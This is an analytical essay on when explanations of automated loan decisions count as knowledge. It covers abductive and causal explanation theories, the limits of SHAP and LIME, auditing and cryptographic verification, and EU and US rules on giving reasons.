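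An example from Aristotle supports this view. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) discusses his distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing why. Aristotle observed that the planets do not twinkle and that heavenly bodies which do not twinkle are near, so the planets must be near. Someone who reasons this way knows the conclusion through a valid argument, but the argument does not explain why the planets are near, since they fail to twinkle because they are near. To explain a fact, it is therefore not enough to know true premises that entail it, because the premises must also describe what the fact depends on.

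Abductive explanations mostly avoid this problem because a term can include only inputs, and the decision is the output. The problem can still arise when one input is a sign of another, as with the clinic that appeared to clear a man for an X-ray because he was male.

Any event depends on many facts, which creates a difficulty for Salmon and Craver. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), borrows an example from N. R. Hanson about a death on the road. A physician attributes it to haemorrhage, a lawyer to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake block, and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the bend. All four may be right, and nothing about the crash itself makes one of these facts the explanation.

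Defenders of the view can answer that our interests determine which question we ask, but not which answers are true. The carriage-builder's interest in brakes did not make the brake block defective. This reply works especially well for classifiers. Once we fix the features and the possible instances, the rule alone determines which terms explain Bob's refusal, whoever is asking. But people choose the features, and if the bank's table recorded Bob's nationality instead of only whether he is an EU citizen, the same refusal would have a different explanation.

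### Explanations as relative to what we know or ask

Carl Hempel argued in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that statistical explanations depend on what we know. When a patient recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin, we explain this by saying that most patients treated this way recover. But if he had a resistant strain, most patients like him do not recover. Both statistics may be true, yet they lead us to expect opposite outcomes. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to take account of all the relevant information available at the time, so an explanation may no longer count as one after a new discovery.

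Hempel did not extend this argument to deductive explanations, in which a law and some particular facts entail what happened. If those premises are true, no further information can undo the entailment. The abductive explanation of Bob's refusal is of this kind. Its law is that the bank refuses everyone who has no permanent job and is not an EU citizen. Hempel's argument therefore gives no reason to make explanations of a classifier's decisions relative to anyone's knowledge.

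Peter Gärdenfors went further in *Knowledge in Flux* (1988) and made all explanation relative to what a person knows. Suppose we ask why a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If we already know that he worked with asbestos for years, hearing about his job explains nothing to us, but hearing that asbestos causes lung cancer might. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not that he worked with it, needs to hear about his job instead.

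Gärdenfors defines an explanation of an event as something a person was unsure of that would have raised her probability for the event before she learned that it had happened. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that this confuses correlation with causation. Under this definition, a falling barometer would explain rain because it makes rain more probable. Gärdenfors's conditions also allow an event to help explain itself. If a forest fire has some explanation, then "the forest burned and the road was icy" also explains why the forest burned, provided that we were unsure about the road.

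Van Fraassen instead made explanation relative to a question. He argued that a why-question includes a contrast, which speakers often leave unsaid, and a standard for what counts as relevant. If Bob asks why the bank refused him but accepted his neighbour, who differs from him only in having a permanent job, the answer is that Bob doesn't have one. If he asks why it refused him but accepted an EU citizen with the same salary and no permanent job, the answer is that Bob is not an EU citizen.

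Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that if nothing restricts the standard of relevance, anything can explain anything. An astrologer could ask why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did, count only the positions of the planets as relevant, and receive an explanation. A defender of van Fraassen can reasonably reply that our best science determines which standards are acceptable, but would then be conceding that an explanation has to do more than satisfy the person who asked for it.

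Both sides can therefore accept that people's questions determine which facts are relevant and that the facts determine which answers are correct. They still disagree about whether a correct answer that nobody knows is an explanation or only something that could become one. This disagreement matters little if we say which we mean, as Liu and Lorini do by using separate terms.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition

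Halpern and Pearl combine the two ideas by making an explanation relative to what an agent knows and also requiring it to cite causes. They describe the world with variables and with equations for how some variables determine others. A context gives the values of the variables that the equations don't determine. The agent's epistemic state is the set K of contexts she considers possible.

*Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) revises the definition and applies it to a forest in which a fire starts if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. The agent knows this but does not know which of these events, if any, occurred, so K contains four contexts: neither, lightning only, match only, and both.

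The definition relies on a notion of actual cause. In the simplest case, something is an actual cause of a fire if the fire would not have happened without it. When there is both lightning and a match, we must remove both to prevent the fire, so the actual cause in that context is the pair.

| Clause | What it requires | Why lightning meets it |
|---|---|---|
| EX1(a) | In every context in K where the explanation is true and there is a fire, some part of the explanation is at least part of an actual cause. | Lightning is the cause when it strikes alone, and part of the cause when there is also a match. |
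| EX1(b) | In every context in K, making the explanation true would result in a fire. | A lightning strike would start a fire in all four contexts. |
| EX2 | No smaller part of the explanation satisfies both parts of EX1. | Lightning is a single fact. |
| EX3 | In some context in K, the explanation is true and there is a fire. | This is so when there is only lightning. |
| EX4 | In some context in K, there is a fire but the explanation is false. | This is so when there is only a match. |

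An explanation must satisfy conditions EX1 to EX3, and Halpern calls it nontrivial if it also satisfies EX4. A dropped match also satisfies all four, so the agent has two nontrivial explanations of the fire.

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a match, only the two together explain the fire. This explanation is trivial because an agent who knows how wet the wood is can infer both the lightning and the match as soon as she sees the fire.

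Halpern and Pearl originally made EX4 compulsory, so an agent who already knew the causes had no explanation. They admitted that this sounds odd, because someone who has just discovered a fact may say that it explains everything. They replied that the fact is an explanation relative to what she knew before discovering it.

None of the clauses requires the explanation to be true. If lightning started the fire and nobody dropped a match, the match is still an explanation relative to K. Halpern and Pearl note that people usually expect an explanation to be true and that this condition is easy to add. Even with this condition, an agent who guesses lightning at random and is right has named an explanation relative to her epistemic state, though she doesn't know that it is true.

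### Unknown facts and unknown rules

The agent in the forest example knows the equations but not what happened, while Bob knows all the facts of his case but not the rule. Halpern counts an explanation as trivial if the agent already knows it, whereas Liu and Lorini require the agent to know a subjective explanation. The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because a nontrivial explanation is worth telling the agent, and a subjective explanation is one she has afterwards.

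We can still apply Halpern's definition to Bob. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, point out that if an agent is unsure of the equations, we can add to the context a variable that determines which equations hold. After Bob is refused, his K then contains two contexts, one for f1 and one for f2, with his own features in both.

"No permanent job" is now an explanation. It is an actual cause of the refusal under both rules, since Bob would have got the loan with a permanent job. Citizenship is not a cause under f2, so it fails EX1(a), and salary is not a cause under either rule. The explanation is trivial, because Bob already knows he has no permanent job, but he has none under Liu and Lorini's definition.

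The difference is due to EX1(b), which tests only the contexts that the agent considers possible. Bob is not an EU citizen in either of his contexts, so the explanation can leave out his citizenship, just as we usually leave out oxygen when we explain a fire. An abductive explanation, by contrast, must guarantee the decision for everyone it fits, including an EU citizen with Bob's salary and job situation.

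An observer may have narrowed the rule down to f1 or f2 but know nothing about the applicant. Her K then contains all sixteen combinations of a rule and an applicant. "No permanent job" fails EX1(b), because f1 accepts some people without one. "No permanent job and not an EU citizen" satisfies every clause, even if the bank uses f2, under which citizenship is irrelevant. EX2 only prevents her from dropping a part that she needs in some context in K, and does not require every part to matter under every rule. Like Bob's condition, her explanation is one she knows to be sufficient and cannot safely shorten.

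Halpern and Pearl had another way to represent doubts about the equations. They let an explanation be a pair of some information about how causes work and some particular facts. Their fourth clause still requires that the agent not already know the particular facts. Bob needs to learn about the rule but already knows all his particular facts, so the definition as written gives him no explanation, whatever he learns about the rule. It also gives none to someone who knows that Mr Johansson worked with asbestos but not that asbestos causes cancer, even though Halpern and Pearl cite this case in favour of including causal information.

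When the classifier is fully known, the two theories are nearly equivalent. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, fix the classifier and let only the image vary. They define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of true feature values that includes part of an actual cause and would produce the decision in every context. They prove that the requirement about actual causes follows from the others under four conditions: the features do not influence one another, they can take any combination of values, they include everything the decision directly depends on, and some input gets a different decision. The other requirements define an abductive explanation. A bank that refuses everybody violates the last condition. Its refusals have no actual cause among the applicants' features, although Liu and Lorini explain them with the empty term.

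### What it takes to know why or to understand

Xu and colleagues treat knowing why as knowing a particular explanation, and a subjective explanation has the same form. But their logic also covers several people, so it can express that Bob does not know why the bank refused him but knows that the loan officer does.

They borrow much of their method from justification logic, which attaches an explicit reason to each belief, but they warn that a justification is not an explanation. The length of a flagpole's shadow can justify a belief about the pole's height without explaining why the pole is that tall. Similarly, Bob's rejection letter justifies his belief that the bank refused him, but it doesn't explain why the bank did so.

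In *Providing personalized Explanations*, Luo, Studer and Dastani (2023) use justifications to describe the hearer. They represent an explanation as a tree that leads from premises through intermediate steps to a claim. For each premise and step, the hearer either has a justification or must use a placeholder. She understands the explanation if no placeholders remain. Having some other justification for the claim is not enough, since that would not show that she can follow this explanation. For example, a child may know from her parents that she should drink plenty of water and still not understand a doctor's explanation of why.

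Suppose the bank tells Bob, "You have no permanent job and are not an EU citizen. We refuse everyone like that, so we refused you." Bob can justify both premises and the inference, so he understands this explanation in Luo and colleagues' sense. Then suppose the bank adds, "We would have accepted you if you had been an EU citizen." Bob has no justification for that claim, so he has to use a placeholder instead. Whether he understands the bank's explanation therefore depends on whether it includes the claim that his citizenship mattered.

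The explainer also needs some idea of what the hearer believes. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) describes three people who share a house with a hole in its roof. After a rainy night the floor is wet. One housemate knows about the hole but slept through the rain, so the explainer tells him that it rained. The other saw the rain but has been away, so she tells him about the hole. If she is wrong about what they believe, her explanations will fail even if they are true.

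Shvo and colleagues use "subjective explanation" differently from Liu and Lorini, to mean a statement that the explainer believes would explain something to the hearer. In their basic definition, a statement explains an event to someone if accepting it leads her to believe that the event occurred, without making her beliefs inconsistent. This works for housemates who have not yet noticed the floor, but not for Bob, who already believes that the bank refused him. Almost any statement, such as that it rained last night, would count as an explanation for him.

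A person may know why something happened without understanding why. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) repeats a well-known example of a child who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the fire happened but cannot say how faulty wiring starts fires. Wei's logic ranks understanding by level. Knowing why is level 1. Everyday understanding is level 2, which also requires an explanation of why the first explanation works. Typical scientific understanding is at some higher level, and ideal understanding means reaching every finite level.

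By this standard, even a subjective explanation may be limited. If Bob learned that the rule was f1, he would know which features led to his refusal, but not why the bank treats non-citizens differently. He could not learn that from any table of the bank's decisions.

Bob knows that one of two terms explains his refusal, and Wei's scale also offers a way to treat this disjunction. We could combine the terms into a single explanation that is available under both rules, but it would not identify which term is the right one. Wei allows such combinations and gives them a lower grade than either part. If either part has only grade 1, the combination has grade 0, which is too low for Bob to count as knowing why. If both have at least grade 2, the combination can still have grade 1, and Bob would count as knowing why in the weakest sense. Halpern and Pearl exclude disjunctive explanations. If they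 allowed them, "lightning or an arsonist" could explain a fire as long as the agent considered some third cause possible, but a disjunction of all the possible causes could not. They find this distinction artificial.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), describes someone who learns the history of the Comanche from an accurate book but could easily have picked up an inaccurate one. Kvanvig holds that this reader understands the history even if luck prevents him from knowing it. Duncan Pritchard argues in *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010) that whether luck rules out understanding depends on the kind of luck. In his example, we ask why a house burned down and get the right answer from a man who is only dressed as a fire officer, so we do not understand why it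 burned down. Bob's coin is more like the man in costume than the accurate book, since nothing connects it with the bank's rule.

### Explainability as a property of a system

Finkbeiner and Siber ask whether a whole system gives people the knowledge they need. They describe explainability as an intended flow of information about what would have changed an outcome. In their hiring example, the system is explainable if every applicant who gets no offer knows of a particular application that would have succeeded.

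Applicants know why they did or did not get an offer only if they can see afterwards what the recruiter wanted. Showing them this would not affect who gets an offer, so a system can become explainable without changing how it decides.

In another version, the applicant can see the recruiter's preferences but cannot qualify as an accountant. When the recruiter wants an accountant, no application she could have made would have succeeded, so this version fails the original requirement. It meets a weaker requirement that also accepts explanations outside her control, such as "she would have got the offer if the recruiter had wanted someone in sales". Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can check whether a given system with finitely many states meets such requirements.

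The bank's refusal is explainable by this standard, since Bob knows that a permanent job would have got him the loan, but he doesn't know any abductive explanation of the refusal. Finkbeiner and Siber's requirement is easier to meet because it concerns a single change to his application, whereas an abductive explanation also depends on how the bank treats other people.

### When truth is enough

An auditor of the bank's rule can use Bob's guess even though he has no grounds for it. She can check it against the table for f1, and the result does not depend on where the guess came from. She must know the result, but neither Bob nor the bank's staff need to have known it beforehand.

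A correct guess can also be enough to fix something. If a television has lost its picture because the tube is faulty, replacing the tube on a hunch will fix it. But the repairer could not have honestly promised the customer that it would work. Eelink and colleagues argue that we can predict the effects of an intervention only if we know why things happen, so luck may be enough to make one repair but not to plan it.

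Vouching for a reason requires more than the reason being true. If a loan officer tells Bob why the bank refused him, he assumes she is in a position to know. If it turns out that she picked a plausible reason at random, he has no more grounds for ruling out f2 than he had before, even if the reason is correct. Even philosophers who think an assertion requires only good evidence, not certainty, would not let her guess.

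The knowledge Bob needs to contest a decision depends on his complaint. If the bank has overlooked his permanent job, he can already argue that the mistake cost him the loan. If he wants to argue that his citizenship counted against him, a correct guess is not enough, because he has no answer when the bank denies it. He needs evidence that rules out f2, such as a loan to an EU citizen with a good salary and no permanent job.

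How certain Bob must be is open to dispute. Knowledge in Liu and Lorini's sense must hold under every admissible rule, while civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely than not. If Bob considers f1 and f2 equally likely, he falls just short of the courts' standard, and a little evidence for f1 would be enough to meet it. Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that probability alone should ever be enough to win a case. In many places the law also requires lenders to give reasons, so that applicants need not find the evidence themselves.

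## When an explanation from someone else can be trusted

Suppose the bank writes to Bob, "We refused your application because you have no permanent job." This explanation is false because the bank uses f1, under which an EU citizen with Bob's salary and no permanent job would have got the loan. But Bob cannot tell this from the letter, because he has no permanent job and the bank did refuse him.

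### What the recipient relies on

Anyone who explains the refusal to Bob has admissible rules of her own. Her explanation is certain to be correct if the four conditions in this table hold. The second column shows how each can fail while the others hold.

| Condition | How it can fail in Bob's case |
|---|---|
| Her admissible rules include the actual one. | A debt adviser is convinced that the bank ignores citizenship, so she has wrongly ruled out f1. |
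| She checked the explanation under all of them. | The adviser considers both f1 and f2 possible, but her software tests only past applications, and none came from an EU citizen with a good salary and no permanent job. |
| She reports what she found. | A loan officer knows that the rule is f1 but would rather not mention citizenship. |
| The rule has not changed since the decision. | The bank refused Bob under f1 and then switched to f2. An employee runs the explainer on the new rule. |

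In all four cases, Bob hears that he was turned down because he had no permanent job. He would hear the same if the bank had used f2 and nothing had gone wrong. Only the loan officer is lying, so judging people's sincerity would not protect Bob in the other three cases.

A mistake can also add a reason that played no part in the decision. If the bank had refused Bob under f2 and then switched to f1, the employee would tell him that his citizenship counted too. Bob might then sue the bank for discrimination, even though f2 does not use citizenship.

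Unlike the ideal agents in Liu and Lorini's logic, real advisers can be wrong about the rule, and an adviser who is wrong feels as sure of her explanation as one who knows the rule.

If Bob knows that all four conditions hold, he can learn more from an explanation than why the bank refused him. If someone he knows to be reliable told him "no permanent job and not an EU citizen", he could discard f2, and the rule would become a white box for him.

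Bob would not need to rely on anyone if the giver could take him through the whole check, but even an honest and willing giver may not manage this. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) models explaining as a search for a concept that both people already have and that the explainer can connect to the new one. If the explainer has N concepts, all connected, and the listener shares K of them, the search takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average, or 20 attempts when N is 100 and K is 4. Either person may reasonably give up before then, leaving the listener to take the explanation on trust or do without it.

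### Scores and approximate rules

Most explanation tools do not return abductive explanations. SHAP, one of the most popular, gives each feature a score. It compares the classifier's average output with and without that feature fixed at its actual value, and averages the difference over the possible selections of other fixed features. If we count acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0, and treat the eight kinds of applicant as equally common, Bob's scores are:

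| Feature | Score under f1 | Score under f2 |
|---|---|---|
| no permanent job | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| good salary | +0.08 | 0 |
| not an EU citizen | −0.29 | 0 |

If the scores were correct, Bob could work out which rule the bank used, because he has only two to choose between. Someone who knows less about the rule may learn nothing from correct scores.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this precise in terms much like Liu and Lorini's. The recipient starts with a set of functions she considers possible. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it restricts how the remaining functions can classify a random sample of other inputs. Ruling out functions is not enough if the rest can still produce every pattern of predictions that was possible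 before.

SHAP scores are provably uninformative to someone who thinks the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. The same is true of an anchor (a rule with a stated precision) if its precision is below 1, for example if 95% of the applicants who fit it get the same decision. A counterfactual (an input that gets a different decision) is also uninformative unless the recipient knows that it is the closest one. These results assume that features are numerical and can take any value, and that every region has some probability of containing an input. They hold even if whoever gives the explanation is honest and calculates everything exactly.

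The proofs rely on the flexibility of deep trees. A tree can make any predictions we want on a finite sample and still be adjusted elsewhere, in regions as small as we like, to have the required explanation. For the same reason, a hundred explanations are no better than one, provided, in the case of anchors, that their regions do not overlap. But a limit on the tree's depth also limits the number of regions we can adjust, so all these explanations become informative if the recipient knows such a limit.

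An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative however deep the trees are, because it determines the decision throughout a region. Such an anchor is a sufficient condition, except perhaps on inputs whose total probability is zero. A recipient can therefore learn something from an abductive explanation even if she knows almost nothing else about the classifier, provided she can trust that the explanation has no exceptions.

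### What attribution scores cannot establish

People often use scores like SHAP's to decide what to change. If income has a positive score, they assume that earning more would help. This can be wrong even for a model with only one feature. Suppose the model's output rises with income up to €3,000 a month and falls after that. The output for an applicant who earns €3,500 may still be above average, so her income gets a positive score, although earning more would lower the output.

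*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result about attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this instance and its average output over a reference population. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method popular for neural networks, both have these properties.

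A user sees the scores and has to say which of two ways the model responds to small changes in one feature, such as rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues measure her by the models on which she does worst. On those models, her chance of recognising a rising model and her chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1. She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives her one half for each.

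The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the reference population lies outside the range of small changes in question.
- The possible models include ones that respond in either way near the applicant and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the applicant is compatible with any score, because we can change the model far from the applicant to get the score we want. Bob's table has only yes/no features and two admissible rules, so the theorem does not apply to it.

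A worst-case result doesn't show how well the scores work on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. Under mild conditions on the reference population, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing when used to judge whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. On simple tabular data, some methods that use only the model's behaviour near the instance did better, including LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs there. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

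Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs instead. Bob would be doing this if he asked the bank about an EU citizen who is otherwise like him.

### How often the tools are wrong

A user may also take the features that a tool picks out to be sufficient for the classifier's decision. The strictest test is to search all possible inputs for one that has those features but is classified differently. Most of Anchor's explanations failed that test in Marques-Silva and colleagues' bankruptcy experiment. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had earlier tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor on boosted trees, in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). On most of their datasets, the great majority of the explanations were inadequate when checked against every possible input.

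A single exception among billions of possible inputs is enough for an explanation to fail, even if no real applicant resembles it, so these results do not mean that the tools mislead most applicants in practice. But a person who wants to know that a term is sufficient has to care about that exception, since she may be unable to tell how rare it is.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured a different kind of error by simulating data in which they knew how each feature affected the outcome, training models on the data, and comparing SHAP's and LIME's explanations with those known effects. The explanations often looked accurate on average but were sometimes far off, even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. The errors matter because about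 42.5% of the 181 studies they reviewed treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Even a correct account of why the bank's model refused Bob would not show that people without permanent jobs are worse at repaying loans.

### Invented rules

The loan officer in the table above lied by leaving something out. A dishonest provider can also have a tool produce a perfectly accurate explanation of the wrong rule. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour and gives them some other reason. They describe how to automate the trick:

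1. Decide the case with the real rule, including any features that the provider wants to hide.
2. Find a second rule that ignores those features and gives the same decision in this one case.
3. Explain the second rule's decision.

The second step is easy. Suppose the bank wants to hide its use of citizenship. There are 16 possible rules that look only at job and salary, and 8 of them refuse people with a good salary and no permanent job. The bank can pick any of these 8. In general, half the rules that ignore the hidden features match the decision being explained, because reversing every decision of a matching rule gives one that doesn't match, and vice versa.

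For decision trees, Le Merrer and Trédan give a method that replaces each test of a hidden feature with the branch the applicant followed. For example, a tree for f1 might test the job, then the salary, then citizenship. Bob followed the "not an EU citizen" branch, which ends in refusal. Replacing the citizenship test with that refusal gives f2, which refuses everyone without a permanent job, so "no permanent job" correctly explains f2's decision about Bob.

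Bob can check that the explanation is true of him and consistent with the decision he received. The deceptive explanation passes both checks. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no user can detect the deception from a single explanation, because any single case fits some rule that ignores the hidden features.

Comparing two cases can reveal that an explanation hides a feature the rule used. Le Merrer and Trédan call two inputs an incoherent pair if they differ only in hidden features but get different decisions. A rule has such a pair if and only if it uses a hidden feature. Bob forms one with the EU citizen who has a good salary and no permanent job, but this is the one applicant whose treatment he does not know. An applicant with a permanent job would learn nothing by changing her citizenship on the form, because f1 would accept her either way.

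To see how rare such pairs might be, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as the hidden features. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they gave a customer another customer's values for all four, and in 0.27% when they swapped only sex and marital status.

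At those rates, an investigator would need about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one. (Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 and 2,555, which are the numbers for 99.9%.) Finding none would not show that the bank ignores these features, because it may use them even more rarely. The bank can also limit how many applications one person may submit.

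### Auditing many explanations

Customers could pool their letters, or a regulator could collect them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many letters an auditor would need to check the explanations if she sees only random applicants, the decisions on them and the explanations they received. In its framework, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the classifier there. Sufficient conditions fit this description because the region contains everyone who satisfies the term, and the rule gives them all the same decision.

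An explanation's error is the share of people in its region for whom the simple rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and tries to estimate the share of applicants whose explanations have an error of at least γ. The difficulty depends mainly on λ, the probability that a random applicant falls into the smallest region.

| | Number of applicants | What it means |
|---|---|---|
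| Lower bound | about 1/(ε · λ^(1 − cε)) | With fewer than this, every auditor has some classifier and explainer on which she is wrong at least a third of the time. |
| Upper bound | about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) | With this many, one particular auditing method very probably succeeds on any classifier and explainer. |

Here ε is the inaccuracy the auditor tolerates, and c is a constant. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. For small ε, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles the work.

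The lower bound requires ε < 1/48, γ < 1/3 and λ < ε². It also requires that every possible applicant have at least one feature whose exact value nobody else is likely to share, such as weight measured with perfect precision. A table of yes/no features like Bob's does not meet this requirement.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other people who fit it, and a long explanation may fit too few. Suppose each feature is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others. A term with 20 parts then fits about one applicant in a million, so an auditor with 100,000 letters would probably find nobody to compare with the person who received that explanation.

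Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that accurate explanations sometimes have to be this narrow. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. They consider explanations that apply a linear rule within a ball around a point on the outer sphere. Any such explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum share is less than a billionth.

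They conclude that people who see only decisions and explanations often cannot verify the explanations, however well they organise, and that the auditor needs more access to the model. They also warn that explanations can pass the audit and still mislead. One reason is that the audit tests whether a term is sufficient but not whether it is minimal. If the bank used f2 and told Bob that it refused him for having no permanent job and not being an EU citizen, the audit would find no error, although his citizenship did not affect the decision.

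Just choosing the inputs would help the auditor a great deal. She could invent applicants who fit a term and submit them. If 300 random ones all got the expected decision, she could be 95% confident that the term fails for fewer than 1% of the people it fits, but she would not know that it is sufficient.

### Verified explainers and cryptographic proofs

One line of research tries to replace trust in the giver of an explanation with a proof that the program computing it is correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (Hurault and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves the query procedure for monotone classifiers correct in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. It then extracts a working explainer from the proof, so no programmer has to rewrite the procedure by hand and risk introducing an error. It also shows that the procedure works for a larger family, which it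 calls stable classifiers. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends the work from computing single explanations to listing them, again for monotone classifiers.

The proof guarantees a correct explanation only if the classifier belongs to the family the proof covers. Suppose a bank lends only to people who earn between €2,000 and €6,000 a month, which is not a monotone rule. For an applicant who earns €1,000, the procedure would try the lowest and highest possible incomes and find a refusal at both. It would then wrongly report that income did not matter, even though the code ran exactly as its designers proved it would.

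The proof also cannot show that the bank gave the explainer the rule it used for Bob, or that it passed on the explainer's answer unchanged. Of the four conditions, a verified explainer covers only the checking, so Bob still has to trust the bank for the rest.

Cryptography can help with some of the rest. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a bank that wants to keep its model secret. The bank publishes a commitment, a string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later find different weights that match it. For each application, the bank sends the customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights, without revealing anything more about them.

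LIME examines the model at random points near the applicant, so a dishonest bank might pick points that make the bank look good. To prevent this, the bank and the customer each supply a random number, and a fixed public function turns the two numbers into the points. The bank then has to prove only that LIME's linear model is close to the best possible one, which takes much less work than proving every step of the fitting.

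Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small models, including neural networks with two layers of 16 units. With standard LIME, the bank took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the customer took about 0.12 seconds to check it. A version that first looks for a nearby point with a different decision took almost five minutes per proof.

The bank can no longer use one model to decide and another to explain, which rules out Le Merrer and Trédan's trick. It also cannot change the model without publishing a new commitment. However, the customer learns only what LIME returns for this model, and LIME does not look for sufficient conditions. Yadav and colleagues point out that a bank could train a biased model so that its LIME explanations look harmless. The proof would still be valid even though the explanation was misleading. Preventing this would require a further proof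 about how the bank trained the model.

The same cryptography could support abductive explanations, and for a monotone rule there would be little to prove. In Bob's case, the bank would have to prove only three decisions from its committed model: it refuses Bob, it would accept him with a permanent job, and it would accept him as an EU citizen. The first decision shows that "no permanent job and not an EU citizen" is sufficient for refusal, because Bob already has the only other feature that could help. The other two show that neither part is redundant. Bob would also have to know that the model is monotone.

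### Whether a lender may plead that its model is opaque

Few lenders offer proofs of this kind, so applicants depend on what the law requires lenders to tell them. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this requirement in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, so she could see that something was wrong with the information. Bob could not see this from his letter.

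The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judgment of February 2025 requires the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Simply handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough.

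This makes it hard for a lender to argue that nobody can understand its model, since such a lender could not describe what it actually applied. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an explanation of some other rule that happens to fit the case. They do not clearly require an abductive explanation. The Court suggests that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell Bob that he would have got the loan if he had a permanent job, but he already knows that.

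A company may instead claim that its model is a trade secret. Under the judgment, it must then show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Bob might therefore never see the rule himself, but someone with the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend could compare the rule with what the bank told him.

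Lenders that buy credit scores might also have argued that they did not calculate the score and that the scoring agency did not make the decision. The Court had largely ruled out this argument in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

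Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a decision made using a high-risk AI system significantly harms a person's interests. Whoever used the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The Act counts most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help applicants whose cases a clerk also reviewed.

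In 2026, however, the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The delay's effect on Article 86 is less clear, because the article is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but depends on that chapter to determine which systems are high-risk. Until this is settled, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim like Bob's.

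In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may not just say that the applicant missed the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that lenders cannot use an algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with dozens of other documents in 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act itself.

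The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be factors it actually considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If f1 belonged to an American bank, the bank could not lawfully give "no permanent job" as its only reason for refusing Bob. But it would not have to say how each factor counted against him, or that the two together were sufficient for refusal.

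The commentary also describes acceptable ways to select the reasons, such as listing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. This works well for a traditional scorecard, which adds separate points for each factor, so the lender can see how many points a better value would have added. In a model whose features interact, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A lender could apply an equivalent method with SHAP scores in good faith and still give an applicant reasons that do not identify what would have changed the decision.

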